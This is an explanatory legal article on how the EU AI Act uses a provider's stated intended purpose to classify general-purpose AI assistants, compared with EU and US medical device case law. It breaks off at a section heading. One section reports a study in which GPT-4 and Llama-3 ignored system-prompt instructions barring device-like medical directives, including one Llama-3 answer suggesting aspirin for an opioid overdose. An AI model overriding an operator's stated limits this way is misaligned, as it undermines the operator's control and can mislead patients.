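# Determining the intended purpose of general-purpose AI for risk regulation

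## Why risk rules ask what an AI system is for

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers of risk based largely on their *intended purpose*, meaning the use the maker intends, as described in the maker's instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well enough for a tool with one clear purpose, such as a program sold to banks for scoring loan applicants. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are harder to classify because people use them for almost anything that involves words.

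Suppose a private school subscribes to a general-purpose AI system. The head uses it to draft a letter to parents about a broken boiler, the deputy uses it to rank thirty applications for a teaching post, and a teacher uses it to grade an essay, with the grade going on the pupil's report. The software is the same in each case, so it is unclear which risk tier it belongs in.

### The tiers, and why purpose decides between them

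The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are the next level, and companies may sell them if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that a chatbot must let people know they are talking to a machine, and a system that generates text or images must mark its output as artificial. The Act sets no rules for the remaining systems, which it treats as minimal risk.

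The letter about the boiler would trigger at most the transparency duties, but ranking job applicants and grading schoolwork are both on the high-risk list. The school's tasks therefore fall into two tiers, and the Act has no way to move a system between tiers each time its use changes. Because most of the high-risk requirements bind the maker before the product reaches the market, someone has to decide what the assistant is for before any school uses it.

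The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the software alone determines neither. Software that can rank texts by merit does little damage when an editor uses it on headlines, but it can deprive someone of a career when an employer uses it on job applications. The Act's requirements also depend on a purpose. In the definitions that the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, the "performance" of a system means its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Accuracy is always measured on some task, so a maker who could not name the task would hardly know what to test.

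Officials therefore ask about purpose early. The checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts with whether the product is an AI system, then covers its intended purpose before any of the rules that define high risk. In *High-risk AI systems*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls intended purpose "a decisive factor".

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

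Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One is based on existing product law. Under Article 6(1), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be intended as a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex I covers medical devices, toys and radio equipment, among other things. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. Hermanns and colleagues stress that being a toy or a medical device is not enough in itself, since many product laws require outside assessment for only some of the products they cover.

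The other route, Article 6(2), concerns uses in sensitive parts of life, and it is the one that matters for the school. *Annex III* lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

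The annex lists particular high-risk uses within each of these areas, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates (employment), evaluating learning outcomes (education), and assessing a person's creditworthiness (essential services). A system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas. For example, a program that only assigns classes to rooms is used in education, but that use is not on the list.

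All but one of the entries describe their systems by intended use. The exception, on remote biometric identification, refers to purpose indirectly, because Article 3 defines such a system as one "for the purpose of identifying natural persons".

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk of harm. The exemption covers systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve completed human work, spot patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare an assessment that someone else will make. A provider who relies on it must document the reasoning and register the system. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants on their CVs very probably profiles them.

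The profiling exception depends on what the system does, whatever its maker intended. Part of the definition of a safety component also applies regardless of intent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) rewrote that definition. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the law's preamble adds that the provider determines that purpose. But the definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, even if the provider intended it only for convenience.

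The same law added the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and intended purpose matters less to it than to anything in Annex III. A company may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also may not sell one whose design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless it has built in adequate safeguards. The maker of a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban just by describing the product as an art tool. Legislators could have written a similar test for ranking job applicants, but for that and the other uses in Annex III, nearly everything still depends on the intended purpose.

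### What high-risk status costs

If an AI system is classed as high-risk, its provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, train and test it on data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, and ensure that the system logs its operation. The provider must also supply instructions that let users interpret the output, and the system must allow human oversight and have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before the system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a formal demonstration that it meets these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider can carry out the assessment itself. Once the system is on the market, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents, as the Bundesnetzagentur summarises.

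Applying the requirements for high-risk systems is laborious but clear when a system has one use. If an assistant has thousands of uses, a wrong guess about its purpose either imposes every requirement on a product that mostly drafts letters or allows a tool that ranks applicants onto the market without meeting any of them.

### Providers, deployers, models and systems

A *provider* develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, free or for money. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the company behind the assistant is the provider and the school is a deployer. A pupil who asks the assistant for help with a birthday poem is neither.

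It is slightly less obvious what the company provides, because the Act separates models from systems but has no general definition of "AI model". It defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that much of this literature also leaves the boundary unclear. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system is the model plus further components, including an interface through which inputs and outputs pass. This matches how most people in the field use the terms. Hermanns and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT as it was in the summer of 2024,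 a system built around the model GPT-4.

The distinction matters because the tiers apply to systems. Hermanns and colleagues imagine a university admissions tool, AutoRa, that sends pairs of applications to a language model, has the model judge which candidate is less suited, and assembles the answers into a ranking. AutoRa is high-risk because deciding who gets into university is on the Annex III list. The model inside it has no tier, and another company could use it to build a recipe finder. AutoRa's provider is still responsible for the whole system, including the quality of training data that it probably cannot inspect, because the model's maker may protect its trade secrets. Hermanns and colleagues doubt that the information model makers must pass on will be enough.

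Models like the one in AutoRa belong to a separate category, *general-purpose AI models*, which display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems. A *general-purpose AI system* is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. The school's assistant is a general-purpose system, but AutoRa is not, because it does only one thing.

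Both definitions are based on capability, so the Act identifies a general-purpose system by what it can do but then has to place it in tiers that depend on purpose. According to Hermanns and colleagues, the original plan covered only AI with a limited number of purposes, such as recruitment tools, and the large language models that arrived in late 2022 put the EU under pressure to adapt it. Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models and kept the tiers. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the resulting law as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by the amount of computation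 used in training, must also evaluate them and reduce any large-scale risks.

A chat assistant falls under both sets of rules. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that when a company builds its model into its own system and puts that system on the market, it has also put the model on the market. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has generally supervised both the model and the system when the same company or group makes them. National authorities still supervise certain fields, including regulated products and critical infrastructure, as well as outside deployers. If the applicant ranking went wrong, the school would therefore answer to a national authority and the assistant's maker to the AI Office.

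### When the rules apply

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because, they said, the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. By October, only one of the promised standards, on quality management, had appeared.

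High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. For a chat assistant, this exemption probably won't last long, because companies often replace the underlying models.

### A purpose for a thing with no particular use

Hermanns and colleagues read the high-risk rules as applying to an assistant like the school's if the provider designates even one high-risk purpose for it. If the provider designates none, the requirements do not apply, even though the system could rank applicants. Hermanns and colleagues recognize the objection that this reading lets providers choose which rules apply to them by choosing how to describe their products. Providers do have some commercial reason not to describe those products too narrowly, since an assistant is worth less to an office if its terms forbid half the things the office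 might want from it.

The reading also assumes that the provider has specified a purpose. A company that advertises an AI assistant for any task has neither listed recruitment among the assistant's purposes nor excluded it. It is unclear whether an assistant made for no particular use has a purpose in the sense the Act requires. If it does, someone must have the authority to say what that purpose is, and the company that sells the assistant, the school that uses it and the regulators that supervise them both could each claim that authority.

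## What "intended purpose" means in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the company that sells an assistant decides its intended purpose, at least in the first instance. Article 3(12) bases a system's intended purpose on what its provider has written about it. The concept comes from EU product safety law, where medical device makers have long worked with it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s intended purpose could define companies’ EU regulatory burden* describes the concept as an awkward fit for assistants such as ChatGPT, which have no specific purpose.

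### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The definition includes the context and conditions of that use and lists the documents in which the provider specifies it.

A *use* is something a person does with the system, such as choosing which of thirty applicants to interview. Comparing texts with a job description is an operation of the software. The word "use" is singular, but a system can have several purposes, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) allow for "many different contexts and applications". Under this draft, one high-risk purpose is enough to make a system high-risk, so a system that its provider intends for evaluating people's creditworthiness is covered even if it has many other purposes.

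Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use intended *by the provider*, so the school's intentions do not count. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the Act for not explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines the intention, which seems overstated given that wording. The law firm makes a better point when it asks whether the provider must state its intention in advance, or whether regulators may infer *oblique intent*. This legal term describes someone who knows that a result will follow from their actions but does not aim at it. A company that knows schools use its assistant to shortlist teachers, and says nothing about it, is in roughly that position.

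An intended purpose also includes the *specific context and conditions of use*, so "analysing text" would be a poor description of one. Hupont and Gómez (2022), two researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, worked out from the draft Act what a fuller description would need. Their paper, *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language*, lists the users, the people the system is meant to be used on, the setting and hardware, the area of application, the inputs and outputs, and the misuses the provider can foresee.

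Small differences in these details can change the tier. In the European Commission's examples, a program that rates companies' creditworthiness from their accounts is not high-risk, but it would be if the provider also intended it to rate individuals' finances. An accounting firm acts on its own behalf when it checks for money laundering because the law requires it, so its software is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. The software could be high-risk under that heading if it were intended for a firm that runs such checks at the request of the police.

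### An intention found in documents

The final phrase limits the purpose to what appears in "the information supplied by the provider", which covers the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation. Regulators therefore look for the intention in this material and do not have to establish what anyone at the company had in mind. A founder's private hope that employers will use the product for hiring does not count if nothing the company supplies mentions hiring. But if the sales page shows a manager shortlisting candidates, recruitment is part of the intended purpose, even if the company can prove that its engineers never thought of it.

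Under this wording, oblique intent would not be enough. Even if a company knows that its customers use a system in a certain way, that use is not an intended purpose unless it appears in the company's own materials.

The definition of intended purpose is slightly circular. It relies on what the company specifies in the instructions for use, which Article 3(15) describes as information that tells the deployer about, in particular, the system's intended purpose. The circularity does no harm when a company writes "for scoring loan applicants", but the definition is little help when a company writes "for any task".

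The instructions are for deployers, the advertising is for buyers, and the technical documentation is for the authorities. Different departments probably write them, so they can easily contradict each other. For example, a company's terms of service might forbid using its assistant for recruitment, while its website describes a headteacher who used it to find a new maths teacher. Article 3(12) does not rank the documents, so its text does not resolve the conflict.

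In its draft guidelines, the European Commission resolves such conflicts against the provider. A ban in the terms of service is not sufficient if the company's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promotes the banned use. Providers should describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials. A single web page that promotes a banned use can therefore widen the intended purpose. Under a more far-reaching rule in the same paragraph, a system presented as broadly applicable is deemed intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. The guidelines will not be binding even after the Commission adopts them, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

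### Objectives, capabilities, actual use and misuse

An AI system's risk tier depends on its intended purpose, which may differ from its *objectives* (recital 12, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*). An objective is the result that the system's calculations aim at. For example, a program might learn from ten years of a firm's records to predict which applicants the firm's recruiters would have invited to interview. The program's objective is to match those past choices, and its intended purpose is to help the firm find good staff. If the recruiters used to overlook women over fifty, a program that does the same achieves its objective but serves its purpose badly.

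A *capability* is anything the system can do. A company might build a menu translator on a large language model that could also rank job applicants. If the company's documents limit the product to translating menus, the ability to rank applicants does not affect its classification. The European Commission reads Article 6(2) to mean that a system cannot be high-risk under that provision if its intended purpose includes none of the uses in Annex III.

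*Actual use* is what people do with the system. Hupont and Gómez give the example of a camera that shoots only when everyone in front of it is smiling. Their sample documentation lists entertainment and leisure as the only area of application and warns against using the camera to monitor emotions at work. They argue that this kept the camera out of the high-risk area of managing workers under the 2022 draft of the Act. They contrast it with an AI camera in a Beijing office, where workers had to smile to get through the front doors, change the temperature or print documents.

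If an office did the same with the leisure camera, the camera's intended purpose would not change. The office might still violate the Act, because the adopted version bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as a use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition covers unintentional misuse as well as deliberate misuse. For example, a deputy head might rank job applicants with an AI assistant without having read its documentation, which excludes recruitment. Misuse can also involve another system. An AI agent that sorts a company's inbox might pass job applications to a summarising tool whose maker never meant it to handle them.

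Misuse is, by definition, use outside the intended purpose. Only an intended use can make a system high-risk, so it matters a great deal whether a common but unadvertised use counts as intended or as misuse.

### Classification before anyone uses the system

The European Commission reads "intended to be used" in Annex III as meaning the intended purpose as the provider defines it. The provider must classify the system before placing it on the EU market or putting it into service, because a high-risk system has to meet the Act's requirements from that moment. The classification does not depend on whether anyone is using the system yet, so a program for ranking job applicants is high-risk from its first day on sale.

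On the European Commission's reading, a provider cannot lower a system's classification by having a person make the final decision, because a human reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people will use it. If the deputy head reads all thirty applications after seeing the ranking, the assistant has still evaluated the candidates. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so it would be odd if that oversight took a system out of the high-risk tier.

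Splitting the work between several programs does not avoid high-risk classification either. One module might extract qualifications from CVs, another score them and a third rank the applicants. The Commission would assess all three as a single system if their joint output materially influences the decision about an applicant. It applies the same principle to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

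### The exemption for minor tasks

Human involvement can matter under Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor work. All four of its conditions concern what the system "is intended to" do. The provider therefore relies on the intended purpose twice, because a system listed for its general purpose may be exempt once its tasks are described more closely.

The exemption is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, so the European Commission interprets it narrowly. Its examples give a fair idea of where the limits lie:

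- **Narrow procedural tasks.** A system may sort school applications by the grade applied for. It may not score or rank them, or label documents as more or less useful, because that is already a judgment about their content.
- **Improving finished human work.** A system may flag errors and contradictions in a completed decision, but it may not put forward a substantially different one.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A system may point out anomalies in a teacher's grading. This condition leaves slightly more room than the others, since a person may go on to change the grades after a proper review.
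- **Preparatory tasks.** A system may show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions. Once it recommends an outcome for the case at hand, it is doing more than preparing the assessment.

Meeting one condition is enough, and the provider does not have to show separately that the system poses little risk. A system confined to such tasks is assumed not to materially influence the outcome. The Act is supposed to be based on risk, but here a description of the intended tasks replaces an assessment of the risk.

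Under the Act's text, a system that in fact profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption, but the European Commission makes intention relevant by telling providers to determine whether the system is "intended to be used to evaluate personal aspects" of someone. Its example is a tool that checks whether hiring decisions depart from the company's past pattern. The tool could otherwise qualify for the exemption, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, even though it does not profile the applicants.

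A general-purpose assistant can hardly benefit from the exemption. Its provider would have to limit it to tasks such as filing and error-checking in every listed area, which would give customers much less reason to buy it.

### The objection that companies classify themselves

The provider writes the intended purpose and decides whether it matches an entry in Annex III and whether the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung object that the Act delegates "critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers themselves" without adequate oversight or effective means of redress. They are especially critical of the exemption. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have applied the requirements to every system on the high-risk list. In 2022 the member states proposed letting providers assess for themselves whether their systems were truly high-risk, and Parliament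 kept the idea. Smuha and Yeung think this further weakens protection that was already limited.

White & Case says businesses are "left guessing" about what the Act means by intention. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) lists both the practical burden of classification and the risk of loopholes and misclassification.

It makes sense for the provider to define the intended purpose first. Before a product is on the market, there are no deployers to observe, and the provider knows best what it has built and tested. A written purpose also gives buyers and regulators something to hold the provider to. The objection therefore has force only to the extent that the Act's checks on the provider are weak.

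Supervision is the most direct check on how providers classify their systems. The European Commission explains that Article 80 lets market surveillance authorities evaluate a classification and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. They can also penalize a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also lets the AI Office, which would supervise the maker of the school's assistant, inspect companies' premises and order them to explain their systems and give it access to them.

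These powers should work well against a company whose documents contradict each other, but they are much weaker against one that has clearly excluded recruitment in all of its documents. On the Commission's reading, that company has classified its assistant correctly. If an inspector discovered that many of its customers were using the assistant to rank job applicants, that would be misuse by the customers rather than an error by the provider.

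Some classifications are visible because systems exempted under Article 6(3) must be registered in an EU database. Authorities can also request the provider's written assessment. According to the European Commission, that assessment should describe the intended purpose, explain why the system is on the Annex III list, identify the condition that exempts it and show that it does not profile anyone. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislators shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept the duty to register, which they consider "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But under *Art 49*, the Act's article on registration, entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section of the database that the public cannot see.

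A bigger gap is that providers must register an exempted system only if they accept that it is listed in Annex III. If a company maintains that its assistant has no Annex III purpose, it has no exemption to register or justify.

Article 9 also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the risks of foreseeable misuse. A company that sells a program for shortlisting applicants should consider that a manager might run it on existing staff to decide whom to dismiss. The duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, and misuse cannot make a system high-risk. If it covered every provider, it would answer much of the objection, because a company could not avoid responsibility for a predictable use by leaving it out of the brochure. As the Act stands, if the maker of a chat assistant has consistently excluded recruitment, Article 9 does not require the maker to consider what happens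 when a deputy head pastes in thirty applications. Article 25 may instead place the provider's duties on the school, if this use counts as changing the assistant's purpose.

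## How medical device law reads a maker's intention

Medical device regulators have classified products by their makers' intentions for decades, so their experience is the closest precedent for the AI Act's approach. The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices defined a device's intended purpose as its intended use according to the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material, as quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*. Article 3(12) of the AI Act uses much the same definition, with a longer list of documents. Under the directive, the intended purpose determined whether a product was a medical device and, if so, which of four classes it belonged to.

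Device law also applies directly to some AI. Software that gives medical advice may be a medical device, which can make it high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

### A brain recorder that was not a medical device

The Dutch company BioSemi makes ActiveTwo, which records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers use it to study cognition. BioSemi's website described it as "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease", and the company sold it without the CE mark that medical devices need in the EU. Brain Products, a competitor that sold similar equipment to clinics and had obtained the mark, argued that ActiveTwo needed one too, because doctors could use it for diagnosis however BioSemi marketed it. The law firm Covington describes the dispute in *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012).

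The directive's wording somewhat favoured Brain Products. It listed the purposes that made a product a medical device. Some mentioned disease or injury, but one was just the investigation of "a physiological process", which fairly describes recording brain waves. Germany's Federal Court of Justice therefore asked the EU court whether a product that investigates such a process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose.

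The EU court held in November 2012 that nobody can require a product to be certified as a medical device if its manufacturer did not conceive it for medical purposes. The judges pointed to the title of the medical devices directive and its constant references to patients, whereas ActiveTwo, the product in dispute, was used on healthy volunteers. They also relied on a 2007 amendment, under whose preamble general-purpose software does not become a medical device when a hospital uses it.

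Covington notes that the ruling leaves unclear what happens if a manufacturer disclaims medical use on the label and then sells the product to a hospital for exactly that use. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had proposed a partial answer, which the court did not take up. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* summarises his view that a product is a medical device if it is by its very nature solely for medical purposes, even if its manufacturer describes it otherwise.

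Under *Brain Products*, the maker of a product with both medical and non-medical uses can largely decide whether it counts as a medical device. The Advocate General's exception would not apply to a chat assistant, since its uses are not solely medical. But BioSemi had explicitly ruled out medical use and sold to laboratories. A company that invites its customers to ask anything has not limited its product in this way, so the case gives it less protection than it gave BioSemi.

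### Prescribing software, one function at a time

In the Snitem case, the manufacturers wanted their software to count as a medical device. A 2014 French decree required certification of software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France asked France's highest administrative court to annul parts of the decree. EU law stops member states from obstructing the sale of devices that carry the CE mark, so device status would have spared the software a second certification in France.

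The French court asked whether software is a medical device if at least one of its functions uses a patient's data to help the doctor prescribe, even though the software does not act in or on the human body. Such a function might, for example, detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2017 that software that checks a patient's data against the drugs a doctor is considering is a medical device "in respect of that function". Use in a medical setting is not enough, because the manufacturer must have intended a specifically medical purpose. Checking the data serves such a purpose, but storing the patient's records or telling the doctor the name of a drug's generic version does not. The software does not have to affect the body directly to qualify.

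If only some modules of a program meet the definition of a medical device, only those modules need the CE mark, and the manufacturer has to identify where they begin and end. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, a single high-risk purpose makes the whole system high-risk.

Snitem's approach suits prescribing software, where the dose checker is a recognisable component. It is hard to apply to the school's assistant because the same model would check two drugs for interactions and draft the letter about the boiler, so there is no module to mark. A company could create one by offering health advice through a separate service with its own instructions and tests, but the ordinary chat window would presumably still answer medical questions.

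### The wristband ruling of 2026

Under both judgments, much depends on the manufacturer's own account of a product's purpose. On 2 July 2026, in *Diagramm Halbach*, the EU court qualified this approach under the Medical Devices Regulation, which has replaced the 1993 directive. The case concerned wristbands that hospitals print with patients' names, dates of birth or barcodes. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026) explains that sellers quite often advertise such wristbands as improving patient safety, and that it was unsettled whether this made them medical devices.

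According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the court treated the manufacturer's statements as relevant and read them from the recipient's perspective, but held that they cannot determine the intended purpose by themselves. Another law firm, Sidley, describes a two-part test that considers what the manufacturer intends and whether the product objectively performs a function for one of the medical purposes in the regulation, which a blank wristband does not. Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device* adds that use in a healthcare setting is not enough to make software a medical device either.

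The court was concerned with manufacturers that claim too much, because the referring court had observed that some may use the CE mark purely for marketing. Makers of chat assistants instead have an incentive to claim too little. Reading their statements the way a customer does could count against a company that disclaims medical use in its terms of service while its product discusses chest pain at length. But the wristband case did not involve such a company, and the objective part of the test is an additional requirement a product must meet to count as a device, so it may not help a regulator who wants to bring a product under device law.

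### The American rule

US law gives the maker's own words less weight. Section 801.4 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements can show this intent, but so can the product's design or composition and the circumstances of its distribution.

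The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the rule, issued its first version in 1952. When the agency revised it in 2021, some commenters argued that only promotional claims should count. The FDA replied in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021) that a company could then escape regulation by leaving out the real use or denying it. Many sellers had already tried to do this. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense labeled "not for human consumption". Another seller sold balloons of laughing gas without a label in the car park at a rock concert, and the court thought the missing label might strengthen the case.

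A dispute over surgeons' gloves is more useful here because it involved an ordinary product. The manufacturer said it did not intend its gloves for medical procedures, but in 1992 a federal court in Puerto Rico found "overwhelming evidence" that it did. The only customer, the US government, bought the gloves solely for medical use, and they were stored with a type of cornstarch used only with medical gloves. The court readily resolved a situation close to the one that *Brain Products* left open.

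A device's design can also contradict its label. The Federal Register gives the example of a stent, a tube that holds a vessel open, whose size suits a different use from the one its maker claims. For software, the FDA may not review a medical function that the company has built in but locked, but the company must get any required authorisation before unlocking it.

### Why knowing about off-label use is not enough

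American doctors may prescribe or use an authorised product for a purpose the FDA has not approved, which is known as *off-label* use. Manufacturers hear about such uses. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* quotes the older rule, under which a manufacturer that knew of another use had to supply labelling for it. Read literally, this made a company responsible for any off-label use it learned about.

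The FDA proposed deleting that sentence in 2015. In 2017 it issued a version of the rule that relied on the "totality of the evidence", but industry groups petitioned against it and it never took effect. Under the 2021 text, the FDA does not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use of an authorised device "based solely on" the firm's knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use the device that way.

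A manufacturer's knowledge of an unapproved use is not enough on its own to establish a new intended use, because the FDA generally does not interfere when doctors judge that such a use is right for an individual patient. If knowledge were enough, a doctor's judgment could give the manufacturer a new intended use and require it to do the associated testing. One commenter wanted the word "solely" removed, so that such knowledge would never count. The FDA refused because it may still consider the knowledge together with other evidence, including evidence unrelated to promotion.

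This protection covers only products, such as stents and pacemakers, that are already lawfully on the market for at least one medical use, and only knowledge of use by health care providers. A general-purpose chat assistant with no lawful medical use does not qualify, so its maker's knowledge that people ask it about their symptoms is ordinary evidence of intent. The FDA does not claim that this knowledge alone would be enough to establish intent.

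The two bodies of law compare as follows.

| Point | EU device law | US device law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intention counts | The manufacturer's | That of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling; a later seller can have a different one |
| Main evidence | Labelling, instructions and promotional material, read as a recipient would | Any relevant evidence |
| Disclaimers | BioSemi's kept ActiveTwo outside the law | Courts disregard them if the other evidence contradicts them |
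| Design | The product must objectively perform a medical function, but the ability to do so is not sufficient | Design can reveal an intention the maker denies |
| Actual use | Use in a medical setting is not sufficient | Relevant, although knowledge of off-label use by health care providers is not sufficient alone |

Article 3(12) of the AI Act takes the European approach shown in this table, since it limits the inquiry to information the provider supplies. The surgeons' gloves would be a hard case under it, because a regulator could cite the type of cornstarch only if the manufacturer's documents mentioned it.

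### Two models that ignored their instructions

If design can be evidence of intent, it matters how general-purpose models respond to requests for medical help. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested such responses against the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. Under that guidance, the software is a medical device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if the clinician cannot review the basis for its recommendation. Software that gives advice in an emergency also counts, because the clinician has no time to review that basis.

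The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024. In the opening prompt, they told the model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation, and that it must therefore not give specific directives, especially about severe acute illness. In each of five specialties, they first asked for routine preventive advice, then for help with an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally posed as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran everything five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each kind of request. They then repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the guidance added to the prompt.

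On preventive care, every final answer followed the instructions, although with the shorter prompt Llama-3 began four answers with device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology. In emergencies, 100% of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like, and adding the 48 examples did not change these overall rates. In response to the intern's plea, GPT-4 gave device-like answers 80% of the time and Llama-3 36%. With the examples, GPT-4's rate fell to 68% and Llama-3's rose to 76%.

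The samples are small, so GPT-4's drop from 80% to 68% is a difference of only three answers. Both models are long out of date, and companies have stronger ways to restrict a model than a paragraph of instructions, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Weissman and colleagues rated all the advice as clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their own sample of answers, where Llama-3 suggests aspirin for an opioid overdose.

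The study does show that excluding a use in words can differ from excluding it in the product. When an ordinary software company locks a function, customers cannot use it. Here the prompt included an instruction not to act as a device, but GPT-4 did not follow it in any emergency. Perfect compliance may not be desirable, either, because some of the forbidden answers told people to do what any bystander should, such as call an ambulance or give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose.

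The study measured what the models do, regardless of what their makers intend, so it did not find that the models were medical devices. The preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), described the answers as violations of the FDA's requirements. The published version calls them only "device-like", which is more accurate because a product has to be a device before its output can break the rules for devices.

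### Chatbots and the regulators in 2025 and 2026

The same team reported in March 2025 that the FDA had not authorised any large language model for clinical decision support. They explained that the agency did not regulate the general models because most carried disclaimers against medical use. This applies the rule leniently, since disclaimers are not supposed to decide a product's intended use.

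An FDA advisory committee then held a public meeting on 6 November 2025 about mental health devices that use generative AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The challenge of evaluating AI products in healthcare*. The FDA also took comments until 1 December on how to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. Neither step changes a product's legal status. A month after the meeting, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argued in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that chatbots that behave like therapists should be regulated as medical devices.

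OpenAI's ChatGPT Health makes the disclaimer harder to defend because it presents health as a purpose in its own right. Martin and Peile (2026), two student authors at Harvard, argue that its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral to care, and that the FDA should treat it as an unregulated medical device. They have a decent case under the American rule, which counts a product's name and setting as evidence of intent. The FDA gives "CardioCalm" as an example of a device name that implies a medical use.

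In Europe, the rulings in *Brain Products* and *Snitem* give the maker of a general chatbot a good argument that device law does not cover the chatbot as long as the maker excludes medical use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result: general-purpose models come with disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. If their makers did intend them to influence clinical decisions, device law would apply, and the existing models would probably not meet its requirements.

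Disclaimers have also become rarer. EMARKETER reports on a study of AI answers to medical questions in which 26% of answers from 2022 carried a warning, but only 1% of those from 2025. Customers who never see a disclaimer that excludes medical use can hardly be expected to consider it when judging what the product is for. This matters if the wristband ruling extends to makers who claim too little.

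### Few uses and a trained prescriber

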